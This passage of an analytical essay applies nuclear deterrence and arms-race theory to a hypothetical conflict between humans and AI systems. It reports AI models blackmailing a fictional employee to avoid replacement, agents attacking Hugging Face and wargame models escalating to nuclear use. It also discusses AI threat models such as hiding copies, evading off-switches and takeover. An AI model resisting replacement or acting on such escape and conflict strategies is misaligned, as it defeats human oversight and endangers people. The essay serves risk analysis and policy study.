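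If a response had an independent 90% chance of clearing each of the six hurdles, it would have a 53% chance of clearing them all. At 80% each, the chance would be 26%.

The attacker also has better information. Wohlstetter warned against assuming that a defender's uncertainty would deter the enemy, because the enemy knows how accurate its own missiles are and can choose when to strike. An AI side that had hidden its hacking ability would likewise know more than humans about its chance of disarming them.

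Wohlstetter's specific fear was soon out of date. The Defense Post (2024) judges that the balance was not delicate, mainly because the United States deployed Minuteman missiles on land and Polaris missiles in submarines from 1960 onwards. In his 1961 budget message, quoted by the U.S. Naval Institute (1964), President Kennedy said that enough forces had to survive a first strike and get through enemy defences to inflict unacceptable losses. Humans facing AI might meet this standard with simple equipment, such as power switches that only a person on site can operate and radios that do not depend on the Internet.

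Equipment that can survive an attack would reduce the problem of speed. An AI side might attack within seconds, far faster than a government can meet, but a surviving force can respond days later. Schelling, in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, argued in 1960 for nuclear forces that "do not have to go off like a match in a fireworks factory". A government that let software decide in order to save time would give up the advantage of being able to wait, and might be handing the decision to the AI side.

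An AI could survive an attack by hiding copies of itself, which a city cannot do. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an essay about rival states, quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who thinks an AGI that hid thousands of backup copies on insecure computers around the world would be "practically impossible to destroy".

An AI side with hidden copies that could survive a human attack would have less reason to strike first out of fear, but humans would also have less to threaten. Nuclear deterrence relies on weapons that are hard to destroy and cities that are easy to destroy, whereas an AI's copies are both its forces and its population, so hiding them protects both.

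### What an AI side has to lose

A hidden copy of an AI can't do anything without a computer to run on, so humans could still threaten the electricity and chips that AI systems need. How much this threat would deter an AI depends on what the AI wants. Stopping the world's chip factories would be a severe loss for a system that wanted to do as much computing as possible. A system that wanted to bring about one particular event might lose nothing it cared about if humans destroyed the system the day after the event. If an attacker would lose only a tenth as much from retaliation as it would gain from success, a 10% chance of success is enough to make attacking worthwhile.

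In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, versions of Claude sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional employee to avoid being replaced. But the scenarios were artificial, and the tests do not show whether the models valued running for its own sake or only as a way to achieve a goal. Threats of destruction might not deter a system that values running only as a way to achieve a goal, because it might accept losing almost all its copies, or even all of them, if something else would finish its work.

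The AI side also has to prefer peace to the risk of punishment. Suppose humans plan to restrict or delete a system even if it behaves, and let D be what it expects to lose that way. Measured from a peace in which humans leave it alone, waiting is now worth −D instead of 0, so an attack pays when

p > (L − D)/(G + L).

With L at 9 and G at 1, the threshold is 90% if the system expects to lose nothing by behaving, and 45% if D is 4.5. If humans will delete the system anyway and retaliation could do nothing worse, D equals L and any chance of success is enough.

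Deterrence between states seems to work in a similar way. The World Economic Forum's *The keys to preventing conflict between countries* (2018) says that large-scale aggression tends to be a last resort driven by intense fear, and that leaving an adversary no way out is a poor way to sustain deterrence. NSI reports that Mazarr recommends a "firm-but-flexible stance" that rules out opportunistic attacks while addressing the other side's vital interests. Humans who wanted to deter AI systems would need to say which actions they would punish and what a system that avoided them could count on.

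### Knowing whom to punish

Unlike a missile, a cyberattack may not leave a track that shows where it came from. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise that tested how people might respond to an attack by rogue AI. In four runs, participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack. They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. If they blamed the wrong one, the US might attack a country that had done nothing.

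In the second turn, set about a week later, the RAND organisers told participants that the attack came from uncontrolled AI agents "without known motives". Even knowing this, many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had spread so far. Deterrence would have been harder still, since nobody can threaten what an enemy values without knowing what that is. These were opinions about an invented attack, and a different scenario might have left the participants more hopeful.

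The guilty party might also be hard to define. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, many of OpenAI's agents took part but at least one refused. They were separate runs of similar systems. If humans answered such an attack by shutting down every copy of a model, the copies that had refused would gain nothing from their restraint. If humans punished only the copies they could prove had taken part, the rest of the AI side might consider the loss trivial.

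Retaliation is a poor answer to small attacks. *AI and the Probability of Conflict* describes a hypothetical long struggle in which each side causes many minor incidents, keeping the damage just below the level the other can detect. No single incident would justify a large response, and the victim might not recognise some incidents as attacks. Making such attacks fail would probably help more than threatening to punish them.

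### What humans could threaten

Humans could threaten to cut the power to particular data centres, withhold new chips or close an AI system's accounts. These measures do limited harm to people, which makes the threat easier to believe. They would work best against systems running in known places, and much less well against systems that had spread around the world.

In a RAND study published in November, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered wider measures that the United States could take alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread globally and posed an imminent, catastrophic threat. He assumed that this AI might be able to survive without human maintainers. He concluded that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable or effective in such a case, and that the most drastic ones would gravely harm humans.

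One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth to produce electromagnetic pulses, which can damage electronics. Vermeer found the effect on computers highly uncertain, partly because buildings protect them well, and large data centres may be especially well shielded. By his rough estimate, it would take 150 explosions to expose a tenth of the world's land to a strong pulse. The pulses could cripple the power grids that people depend on. Other nuclear powers would probably mistake the explosions for a first strike and might respond with their own weapons.

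Shutting down the Internet would avoid that danger. But the Internet has few central points of failure, and most of the systems that would have to be shut down are outside American control. A capable AI might also find other routes. A shutdown would disrupt banks, traffic control, public safety and the armed forces, which all rely on Internet services. Even if it succeeded, it would only stop the AI from spreading and coordinating, and humans would then have to remove the AI without using the Internet. Models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across multiple data centres, as Vox notes in an article on Vermeer's work, so there is no single machine to unplug.

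Vermeer's last option is to fight AI with AI. Specialised programs could spread from computer to computer and either use up the processing power the rogue AI needs or find and delete its copies. He thinks this is more likely to work than the other options, and it would damage less infrastructure. Defenders could also run these programs on whole data centres, while a rogue AI might have to steal computing power in small amounts. However, these tools are still only concepts, and a program with enough freedom to beat a rogue AI might escape human control too.

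Vermeer left deterrence out of his study. A measure that would fail to destroy an AI could still deter it by threatening something it valued, so his verdict doesn't settle whether humans could keep the peace. The verdict probably applies less to AI systems that still need people, since a collapse of the power grid would hurt them badly. His test for the electromagnetic pulse is also useful for judging threats. The attack would have to harm the AI's ability to pursue its aims more than it harmed humanity's ability to survive and respond. An AI side would have little to fear from a threat that failed this test, and might try to provoke humans into carrying it out.

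### Threats that would ruin their maker

Suppose humans have threatened to retaliate if an AI side attacks, but can do so only by destroying their own electricity supply. Once the attack has happened, retaliating will not undo the damage, and unless it prevents further attacks, humans would be better off doing nothing. An AI side that worked this out in advance would have little reason to believe the threat.

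Schelling argued that a nuclear power can credibly threaten to raise the risk of disaster even when it can't credibly threaten to cause one deliberately. Carrying out a threat with a 5% chance of ruin does the side that made it only a twentieth as much harm, on average, as carrying out a threat of certain ruin. Humans might, for example, cut power to one region at a time, with some chance that the failures would spread. Such threats are more believable because they leave disaster to chance, but they also make an accident more likely.

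Another answer is to automate the decision to retaliate. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (Kahn, 2014), a reprinted extract from his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, imagines a computer connected to a device that could kill everyone on Earth. The computer would set off the device if five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, so an enemy could not hope that American leaders would lose their nerve.

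According to the Hudson Institute, Kahn thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, non-accident-prone and controllable. The doomsday machine does well on the first three, but Kahn rejected it because it leaves no room for human intervention if deterrence fails or the computer makes a mistake. He also expected the other side to build its own machine, with its own list of forbidden acts. The two lists would almost certainly conflict, because the first rule on each would probably forbid the enemy to have such a machine.

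The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, also called "Dead Hand", was milder. It was to launch command missiles that would send firing orders to other missiles. One design used sensors that would respond automatically to the light, shock or radiation of a nuclear attack. Former officials disagree about whether this version entered service. Burr and Savranskaya report that one general said the Soviet Union had stopped developing it because it was too dangerous and unreliable, while several others said it was deployed but would be switched on only in a crisis.

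The Soviet government also kept the system secret, but a device can't deter an enemy that doesn't know about it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from a line in the film *Dr. Strangelove* about the same mistake. Secrecy would make sense if the system was meant to reassure Soviet leaders that they could wait before responding to a warning, rather than to deter the enemy.

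People could set up automatic retaliation against AI without threatening to kill anyone, by building data centres that lose power unless people renew their permission every day. An AI side that killed or disabled those people would then lose its computers without anyone giving an order. But the AI might forge the renewals, coerce the people who give them or bring in its own generators. A shutdown could also cut off hospitals that relied on the same computers. Even so, a failure would be easier to reverse than a nuclear launch.

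The AI side could also make automatic threats by writing a simple program to carry them out and letting humans inspect the code, although humans would still have to trust that this was the program actually running. Kahn thought the main reason neither superpower would build a doomsday machine was that both were status quo powers, with much to lose and no need to take excessive risks. An AI side that owned nothing would have less reason to be cautious.

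### False alarms

Deterrence can fail because of an error even if both sides want peace. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He doubted that a real American attack would start with only five missiles, and ground radar had not confirmed them. The satellites had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

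The alarm came at a dangerous time, when each side had reason to take a false alarm seriously. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that from 1981 the KGB's main task was to watch for preparations for a nuclear attack. In 1983, senior Soviet officials feared to varying degrees that the West might strike under cover of a NATO exercise. American war plans included a pre-emptive option, and Soviet commanders had wanted one too.

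A small yearly risk of accidental war adds up. If the risk is 1% a year and each year is independent, the chance of at least one war within 50 years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. At 0.1% a year it is about 5%, and at 5% a year it is about 92%.

With AI, the risk of war may depend more on the number of alarms than on the number of years. Automated systems that watched each other for signs of attack could raise an alarm every day, because unusual network traffic is common. If each alarm had a one in a thousand chance of starting a war, the yearly risk would be 1.2% with one alarm a month and 31% with one a day. Better detectors could reduce the number of alarms, but an AI side that wanted to hide its intentions would try to confuse the detectors.

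Petrov's judgement mattered because the Soviet system let him use it. An automatic system that relied on its sensors would have reported an attack. Ellsberg suggested that the worse attacking looks compared with waiting, the more care leaders will take to avoid accidents, hasty decisions and unauthorised launches. Forces that can survive an attack also reduce the danger, since their owner has time to check the warning.

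### What the record since 1945 proves

The optimists' best evidence is that no nuclear power has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, although several have been bitter enemies. Fear of retaliation also seems to have influenced Soviet leaders. In a 1972 exercise, officers told them that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85% of industry. A general who was present recalled that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, "trembled" when asked to push a button, and checked that it was definitely an exercise. The study that Burr and Savranskaya published concluded that American analysts had overestimated Soviet aggressiveness and underestimated how strongly Soviet leaders were deterred. This evidence comes from interviews held years after the events, so some details may be unreliable, but the interviews agree that the leaders were afraid.

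Survival is weak evidence that the risk was low, however. The chance of getting through 81 years without a nuclear war depends on the yearly risk as follows:

| Yearly risk | Chance of 81 years without war |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 2% | 19% |
| 5% | 1.6% |

The record makes a yearly risk of 5% very unlikely, but it does much less to distinguish 0.1% from 1%. Someone who in 1945 considered only these last two figures, and thought them equally likely, should still give 1% a probability of about 32%. The record is even weaker evidence about wars that kill everyone, because nobody would be left to observe a failure.

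The record is also about governments, which have cities they can't move or copy and usually know who their enemies are. The superpowers had time to correct mistakes. The United States began replacing vulnerable bombers with safer missiles about two years after Wohlstetter's warning, and the Soviet Union later protected its silos and improved its warning systems. If the balance between humans and AI changed within months, both sides might lack the time to protect their forces before the other's next advance.

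## Mutual annihilation: how a war could destroy both sides

If deterrence failed, the war that followed could end in several ways, which differ in what each side could still do afterwards:

| Human side afterwards | AI side afterwards | Ending |
|---|---|---|
| Dead, or scattered survivors | Cannot keep itself running | Mutual annihilation |
| Dead or powerless | Can keep itself running | AI victory |
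| Badly damaged, but can still govern and defend itself | Disabled | Human victory at great cost |
| Can still govern and fight | Can still act and fight | Stalemate |

Work on AI and extinction does not always separate the first row from the second. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies futures in which AI leads to the killing of all or almost all humans by whether anyone meant to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, another institution, an individual or an AI system. The classification does not depend on what happens to the machines. In the paper's story of unintended extinction, robots become most of the world's workers, consumers and voters, and covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. Most of the remaining people starve while the machine economy carries on, so the story belongs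 in the second row.

The first and third rows differ in degree. A war that killed 99.99% of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive. If they were scattered and had no government, humans would no longer be a functioning power, though their descendants might rebuild. If one small country survived with a working government and the AI side did not survive, humans would have won, but with terrible losses. A stalemate leaves both sides able to fight again, as the Korean War did in 1953.

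### Four routes to ruin on both sides

The most familiar way a war could destroy both sides is escalation. It might start with an attack on one data centre or power station, and each side might respond to every attack with a slightly heavier one. When the sides are roughly evenly matched, neither can disarm the other quickly, so both keep the means to escalate. The losing side has the strongest reason to use the weapons it has held back, because it expects to lose them anyway.

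Both sides could also fall because the war destroys something they both need. How much each kind of damage would hurt the AI side depends on whether it can maintain itself:

| What the war destroys | Effect on people | Effect on AI that needs people | Effect on AI that can maintain itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the population, through disease | Direct | Loses the workers who keep it running | Little |
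| Electricity grids | Water, food and hospitals fail | Stops once backup power runs out | Survives if it has its own supply |
| Chip factories and data centres | Lose the services that run on them | Shrinks and cannot recover | Shrinks until it rebuilds |
| Cities | Direct | Loses workers and nearby data centres | Loses nearby data centres |

An AI side might think it could safely release a disease, but it would be right only if it no longer needed people.

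A third possibility is that the AI side outlives its enemy and then fails. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10% of its computers break down each year and nobody replaces them. It would have 35% of them left after ten years and 12% after twenty. If it needed at least 20% of its original computers to design and run the robot factories that would replace human workers, it would have about 15 years to get those factories working. If the war had also destroyed half of its computers, it would have less than nine years. The electricity would probably fail long before the computers did, because power stations constantly need fuel and repairs.

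A capable AI might foresee this and wait until robots could do the work. But it might be wrong about how much it depended on people, or lose control of a weapon it had meant to use sparingly. It might also strike early to avoid being shut down, or not care whether it survived.

As AI becomes more independent, or as Mohseni's θ approaches 1, this route closes and mutual annihilation becomes less likely. But AI can then more easily kill all humans and carry on without them.

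The last route is a war among AI systems that kills the people around them. In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, countries that make almost everything with robots trade less with one another, so diplomacy through trade becomes less effective. Their armed forces put AI systems in control of fleets with tens of millions of drones. During negotiations, leaders show toughness by tightening the rules for when the drones attack on their own. One side crosses a line, and the other side's drones respond too strongly, crossing a more serious line in turn. Leaders who want to stop the escalation struggle to do so, and trying makes them look weak at home. The machines keep fighting as people die, and the war eventually kills almost everyone.

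Whether such a chain dies out depends on how many further attacks each attack provokes on average. If the average is 0.8, one incident leads to an expected total of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 attacks, including the first. At 0.95 the expected total is 20, and at 1 or more it has no limit. If each side's rules called for slightly more retaliation, a border skirmish could therefore become a general war.

Critch and Tsimerman don't say what happens to the drones. If the fleets had destroyed the factories and power stations that supplied them, the war would end in mutual annihilation. If one fleet could keep itself going, it would have won. The war in the story also starts between human states with AI on both sides, so it isn't purely a war between humans and AI.

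In another of their stories, robotics companies fight their own governments. One company secretly develops a disease and a vaccine for its own staff. When a government attacks another robotics company, the first company releases the disease and offers the vaccine in return for its safety. The bargaining fails and most humans die. Like the Soviet Union with its secret launch system, the company could not deter anyone with a weapon its enemies didn't know about. Critch and Tsimerman offer these stories as avoidable possibilities, not forecasts.

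### Why equality and lethality matter

A simple duel shows when a fight is likely to kill both sides. Two people fire at each other at the same moment, and they keep firing in rounds until at least one is dead. Each has a chance p of hitting in each round. The chance that both hit in the same round is p², and the chance that exactly one does is 2p(1 − p). Rounds in which both miss change nothing, so the chance that the duel ends with both dead is

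p² / (p² + 2p(1 − p)) = p / (2 − p).

If each hits 80% of the time, both die in 0.8/1.2, or two thirds, of duels. If each hits 30% of the time, both die in only 18%. When the shooters have different accuracies, a and b, the chance that both die is ab/(a + b − ab), which gives these results:

| Accuracy of first shooter | Accuracy of second shooter | Both die | Only the second dies | Only the first dies |
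|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 67% | 17% | 17% |
| 80% | 30% | 28% | 65% | 7% |
| 80% | 10% | 10% | 88% | 2% |
| 55% | 55% | 38% | 31% | 31% |
| 30% | 30% | 18% | 41% | 41% |

The accuracies add up to 110% in both the second and fourth rows, but both shooters die more often when their accuracies are equal. The chance that both die also can't exceed the weaker shooter's accuracy, because the stronger shooter dies only if the weaker one's single shot hits. Humans fighting a far stronger AI might all die, but they would seldom destroy the AI too.

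Most importantly, the duel leaves out the option not to shoot. Suppose two people whose guns hit 30% of the time have a 20% chance of getting into a duel. The chance that both die is then 0.2 × 0.18, or about 3.5%. If their guns hit 80% of the time, the risk would be the same with about a 5% chance of a duel. The more lethal guns therefore reduce the risk of mutual death only if fear makes a duel at least 74% less likely.

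The duel also assumes that both fire at once. If one fires first and a hit kills instantly, they can never both die. Second-strike capability makes it possible for both to die again. If a dying shooter always fires one last shot, and both hit 80% of the time, both die in at least 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of duels. So the forces that make deterrence work also make mutual annihilation more likely if deterrence fails.

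This duel has only two shooters, and neither can be wounded, surrender or call a truce. Real opponents can stop partway through a war if they can agree on where to stop.

### Why humans and AI might not find a place to stop

Given the payoffs Goldstein assigns to total and limited war, a side should expect to gain from holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. He argues that focal points often give human enemies that confidence. In the Korean War, for example, the United States and China fought only in Korea and did not try to conquer each other.

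Goldstein takes the idea from Schelling, who described such limits as "conventional stopping places or dividing lines". Examples include a coastline and the difference between nuclear and ordinary explosives. The line may be somewhat arbitrary, but it works because each side expects the other to notice it. An attack across water clearly breaks an understanding, while another mile of advance on land might not.

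Schelling also thought it important whether a limit applies to both sides, so that each can answer a violation in kind. An army that spares the enemy's civilians can hope that the enemy will spare its own. Goldstein thinks that humans and AI lack this symmetry in several ways:

- Any general-purpose AI system might take part in the fighting, so there may be no AI civilians for humans to spare in return for the safety of human ones.
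- AI systems may have no farms or cities of their own. Some of their data centres may be inside human cities, where humans could not attack them without killing many people.
- Human armies get weaker as they move away from home, which helps keep distant countries at peace. Distance might not protect humans and AI from each other in this way.
- An AI side immune to biological weapons might see no special reason to avoid them. Nuclear weapons might not seem worse to it than other ways of destroying computers.

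The same problem affects tit for tat, the strategy of treating others as they have treated you. If an AI side shut down a hospital's computers, humans would have no obvious equivalent to shut down in return.

Confusion about which attacks are off limits could start a total war even if both sides wanted to limit it. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the AI side intends to hold back, and a 30% chance that it would cross a line it didn't know was there. If humans can't tell a mistake from a deliberate attack, and the damage is the same, the chance that the AI side stays within the limits is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. That is just below the 50% that humans need in Goldstein's game to hold back themselves, so they would fight without limits.

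Goldstein may understate how much the sides would have in common. Both would need electricity, for instance, so they might agree to leave power stations alone. AI systems trained on human writing would also know which limits people usually respect, even if they had no reason of their own to care about them.

### AI territory and price lists

One of Goldstein's remedies is to give AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica. Humans and AI could then fight over its borders without trying to destroy each other.

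If all the AI side's computers were in its own territory, however, humans could destroy them in a single attack, and the AI side would have a strong reason to strike first. If it kept copies elsewhere, the border would no longer separate the two sides. A territory with its own power stations and factories would also make AI more independent, so humans might start a war to stop the territory from being built. Such a territory would work best if the AI side still depended on imports and had enough protected computers to survive an attack.

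His other main remedy comes from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed in 1955 that governments publish "price lists" for acts of war. In Goldstein's version, humans would announce what the AI side would lose for each attack, perhaps by pairing every human city with a particular cluster of computers. The AI side would know the consequences of an attack in advance, and humans would have an obvious point at which to stop retaliating.

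The difficulty is choosing the right retaliation for each attack. If destroying a city is worth 3 to the AI side and the matching cluster is worth 2 to it, the AI side would gain by destroying the city even if it lost the cluster. Losing the cluster would also matter less to the AI side as it moved work elsewhere or learned to rebuild faster, while humans could never replace the people they had lost. If humans threatened enough damage to be safe, their retaliation might be so large that the war was no longer limited. They would also need to know who had attacked, and to avoid choosing clusters inside their own cities. But a list needs no treaty, and even a rough one would show the AI side which acts humans considered worst.

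Goldstein also suggests clearly separating civilian and military AI systems so that humans could promise to spare the civilian ones. But unlike an untrained person, a civilian system might be ready to fight as soon as someone gave it new instructions, so humans would have to check continuously that it had stayed out of the war.

### Whether AI decision-makers would hold back

Focal points would matter less if AI systems were naturally cautious. Researchers have tested language models in simulated crises, but the models led or advised human states rather than representing an AI side.

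In an early study from 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models escalated, often suddenly and with no reliable pattern. Some started arms races, which in rare cases led to nuclear use. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation. It also describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 newer models, in which models disobeyed their supervisors' commands and launched nuclear strikes, and better reasoning did not remove the problem. The models in both studies are now old.

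Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both sides chose from a ladder of 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. They also announced what they intended to do, which could be a lie. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% of the games included threats of strategic nuclear attack. (Tactical weapons are for use on or near a battlefield, while strategic attacks strike the enemy's homeland.) The models differed in how far they went:

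| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games with strategic threats | Games with all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

After one side took a nuclear step, including threats and alerts, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved concession or surrender, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

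The results also bear on Goldstein's worry about focal points. All three models treated the first use of nuclear weapons as a special threshold, although they saw only verbal descriptions of the options. They still crossed that threshold, which human governments have respected since 1945, but they were much more reluctant to go from tactical use to all-out war.

### How much Payne's games prove

The 95% figure makes the models seem more likely to use nuclear weapons in any single turn than they were. A critical post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, points out that tactical nuclear use or worse made up at most 11% of any model's actions. The two figures can both be right, because if each side had an 8% chance of using nuclear weapons in each turn, 92% of 15-turn games would include nuclear use. An AI side that held back in most of its decisions could still be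 very likely to escalate at some point in a long crisis.

The post mainly criticizes the simulation's accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher, never lower. There were 46 accidents, and they caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme, so only Gemini ever chose all-out war deliberately. Payne says this too, but in one passage he still describes GPT-5.2 as willing to go that far.

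The rules also rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. A game counted as mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war in the same turn. This never happened, and every game had a winner. The games therefore show that the models were willing to use nuclear weapons, but they provide little evidence about whether fear of mutual annihilation would stop them.

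Payne accepts that 21 games are too few to firmly support all his findings. He also can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the stories that came with them. The instructions described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and fond of risk, which may have encouraged aggression. But each model played both leaders, and Payne found that its style changed little between them.

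Panda and Reddie (2026) object in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that wargames exist to study human judgement, and that games between language models produce data only about language models. This is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict how human leaders would act, but a weaker objection to using them to predict the behaviour of AI systems.

The escalation also has a plausible explanation. The best-known books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about ending a nuclear war or accepting defeat. Governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on others believing it. Models trained on these texts may have learned the threats without the doubts that officials kept private. If so, better training might make them more restrained.

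### What newer tests add

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) removed the fear of retaliation by having nine models advise a country with nuclear weapons in a contest with one that had none. The model made one decision, after nine rounds of fixed history, and launching guaranteed victory. Touchent told the models that the country's leaders expected to win, but did not mention the people who would die. Touchent presented the test as a board game because some models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike.

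These are the launch rates of three of the models, over 30 runs in each situation with English instructions:

| Situation of the model's country | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing, and could win only by launching | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| Level with its opponent | 0% | 93% | 100% |
| Winning, so launching was unnecessary | 0% | 40% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4.6 held back unless it was losing. That kind of restraint would do little to prevent mutual annihilation, because a side is most likely to use its most destructive weapons when it faces defeat.

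The language of the instructions changed some of the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never launched when its country was winning and the instructions were in Japanese. Its reasoning in Japanese often mentioned the harm a launch would do to people, although the instructions did not. GPT-5.2 launched in nearly every run in all four languages that Touchent tried.

Jensen and colleagues ran the largest of these tests. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and eight models gave about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8% and 23% of the time. Most of these choices were threats, and no model chose actual use more than 1.9% of the time. When a model was asked the same escalation question five times, with the options in a random order, it chose the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions.

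GPT-5.2 was in all three newer tests. It almost always launched at a defenceless opponent in Touchent's test, but it never deliberately chose all-out war in Payne's games. In Jensen and colleagues' scenarios, it chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons less than a quarter of the time. The same model can therefore look reckless or restrained depending on the rules and the wording. The tests don't show that AI systems are naturally aggressive, but nobody should rely on them to be cautious by nature.

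The models in these tests risked nothing by destroying an imaginary country. A real AI side that wanted to keep its own computers running might be more careful. But if it expected humans to delete it soon, it might behave as GPT-5.2 did when it faced a deadline.

The tests are more relevant to the advice human leaders may get from AI. In *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne told Axios that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that strategists already use such systems as advisers. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Those promises do not cover the advice leaders receive before they decide.

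### The case against total annihilation

Killing every human would be very hard. RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* found that AI could cause human extinction but that this would be extremely difficult, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. The researchers thought nuclear war and climate change were unlikely to kill everyone and saw pandemics as a bigger threat. Vermeer, who also wrote the RAND study of ways to stop a rogue AI, says in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war seem more real to him than AI doom.

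Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI that had taken control could order some people to kill the rest, and would have billions of years to finish. This is a serious objection to RAND's conclusion about extinction in general, but it assumes that the AI has already won. An AI side roughly as strong as humans could not order them to do this. If the AI still depended on humans, its computers would also start to fail soon after the humans died.

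Several disasters together might cause human extinction even if none could alone. If three disasters struck in turn and each killed 99% of the people still alive, only 8,000 of 8 billion people would be left. That calculation assumes that surviving one disaster doesn't make a person more likely to survive the next. But people on a remote island with their own food might survive a pandemic, a power failure and a distant nuclear war because their isolation and food supply would protect them from all three. The scholarly review *Extinction of the human species* says that extinction may seem unlikely but cannot be ruled out.

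Destroying every copy of an AI would also be hard. Suppose there are 1,000 stored copies and each has an independent 99% chance of being destroyed. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. But if no copy had a working computer to run on, the AI side would no longer be a functioning power, though human survivors might later restart a copy.

Wars also tend to become less destructive as each side runs low on weapons and working factories. Two exhausted sides might stop fighting long before either was close to extinction. The main exceptions are kinds of damage that continue on their own, such as an epidemic, a failed harvest or weapons that keep attacking automatically.

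The war might never start. In another 2025 study, RAND researchers examined how AI could lead to a major war and concluded that it was unlikely to trigger one directly, because leaders usually try to manage crises, nuclear deterrence discourages attacks, and institutions and human oversight add safeguards. These reasons come from the history of conflict between states, so they are less reassuring about a war in which one side is not human.

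Together, these arguments make it unlikely that a war would kill every human and destroy every AI system. They are much weaker against the less extreme kind of mutual annihilation. A war could leave millions of people alive without a working government, and thousands of AI copies on computers that nobody could power.

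## How arms races change the odds

How both sides arm beforehand partly determines how likely a ruinous war is and how much damage it would do. In an arms race, each side adds weapons or other sources of power because the other does. Two such races affect the balance between humans and AI. States and companies compete to build the most capable AI. Humans and AI systems could also compete with each other, with humans adding off-switches and monitoring while AI systems made hidden copies of themselves, acquired computers and found ways around the controls.

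States and companies already compete over AI, though people disagree about whether they are racing. A race between humans and AI is mostly hypothetical. In the closest real case, which was small, OpenAI extended its monitoring after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

### When a race settles and when it runs away

Between the two world wars, the British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson described arms races with a pair of equations. Let x be the human side's level of arms and y the AI side's. Each side arms in response to the other at a rate k, while the cost of its own arms restrains it at a rate a. A constant g, the grievance, makes it arm even if the other side has nothing. For two equal sides,

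rate of change of x = ky − ax + g

rate of change of y = kx − ay + g.

Suppose restraint is 1, grievance is 1 and response is 0.5. When both sides have 2 units of arms, each feels a pressure to arm of 0.5 × 2 + 1 = 2 and a restraint of 1 × 2 = 2, so neither changes. Both sides add arms when they have less than this, because the pressure is stronger than the restraint, and reduce them when they have more. If the response rate k is below the restraint rate a, equal sides always settle at g/(a − k), where g is grievance.

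Now suppose the response rate is 1.2. At 2 units each, the pressure to arm is 3.4 and the restraint is still 2, so both sides keep arming. At 10 units the pressure is 13 and the restraint 10, so they arm faster still. If both sides start with nothing, the two races develop like this:

| Time | Arms on each side, response 0.5 | Arms on each side, response 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 8.6 |
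| 10 | 2.0 | 32 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 268 |

Small changes matter most near the threshold. A response rate of 0.9 would settle at 10 units and a rate of 0.99 at 100.

When the sides differ, the race settles if the product of their response rates is less than the product of their restraint rates. A side that responds weakly can therefore stabilize the race even when the other responds strongly. If humans respond at 1.5 and the AI side at 0.5, with restraint and grievance still at 1, humans settle at 10 units and the AI side at 6. But an AI side might have little restraint, because copying software costs little. If both sides respond at 0.5 and human restraint is 1, the race runs away once the AI side's restraint falls to 0.25.

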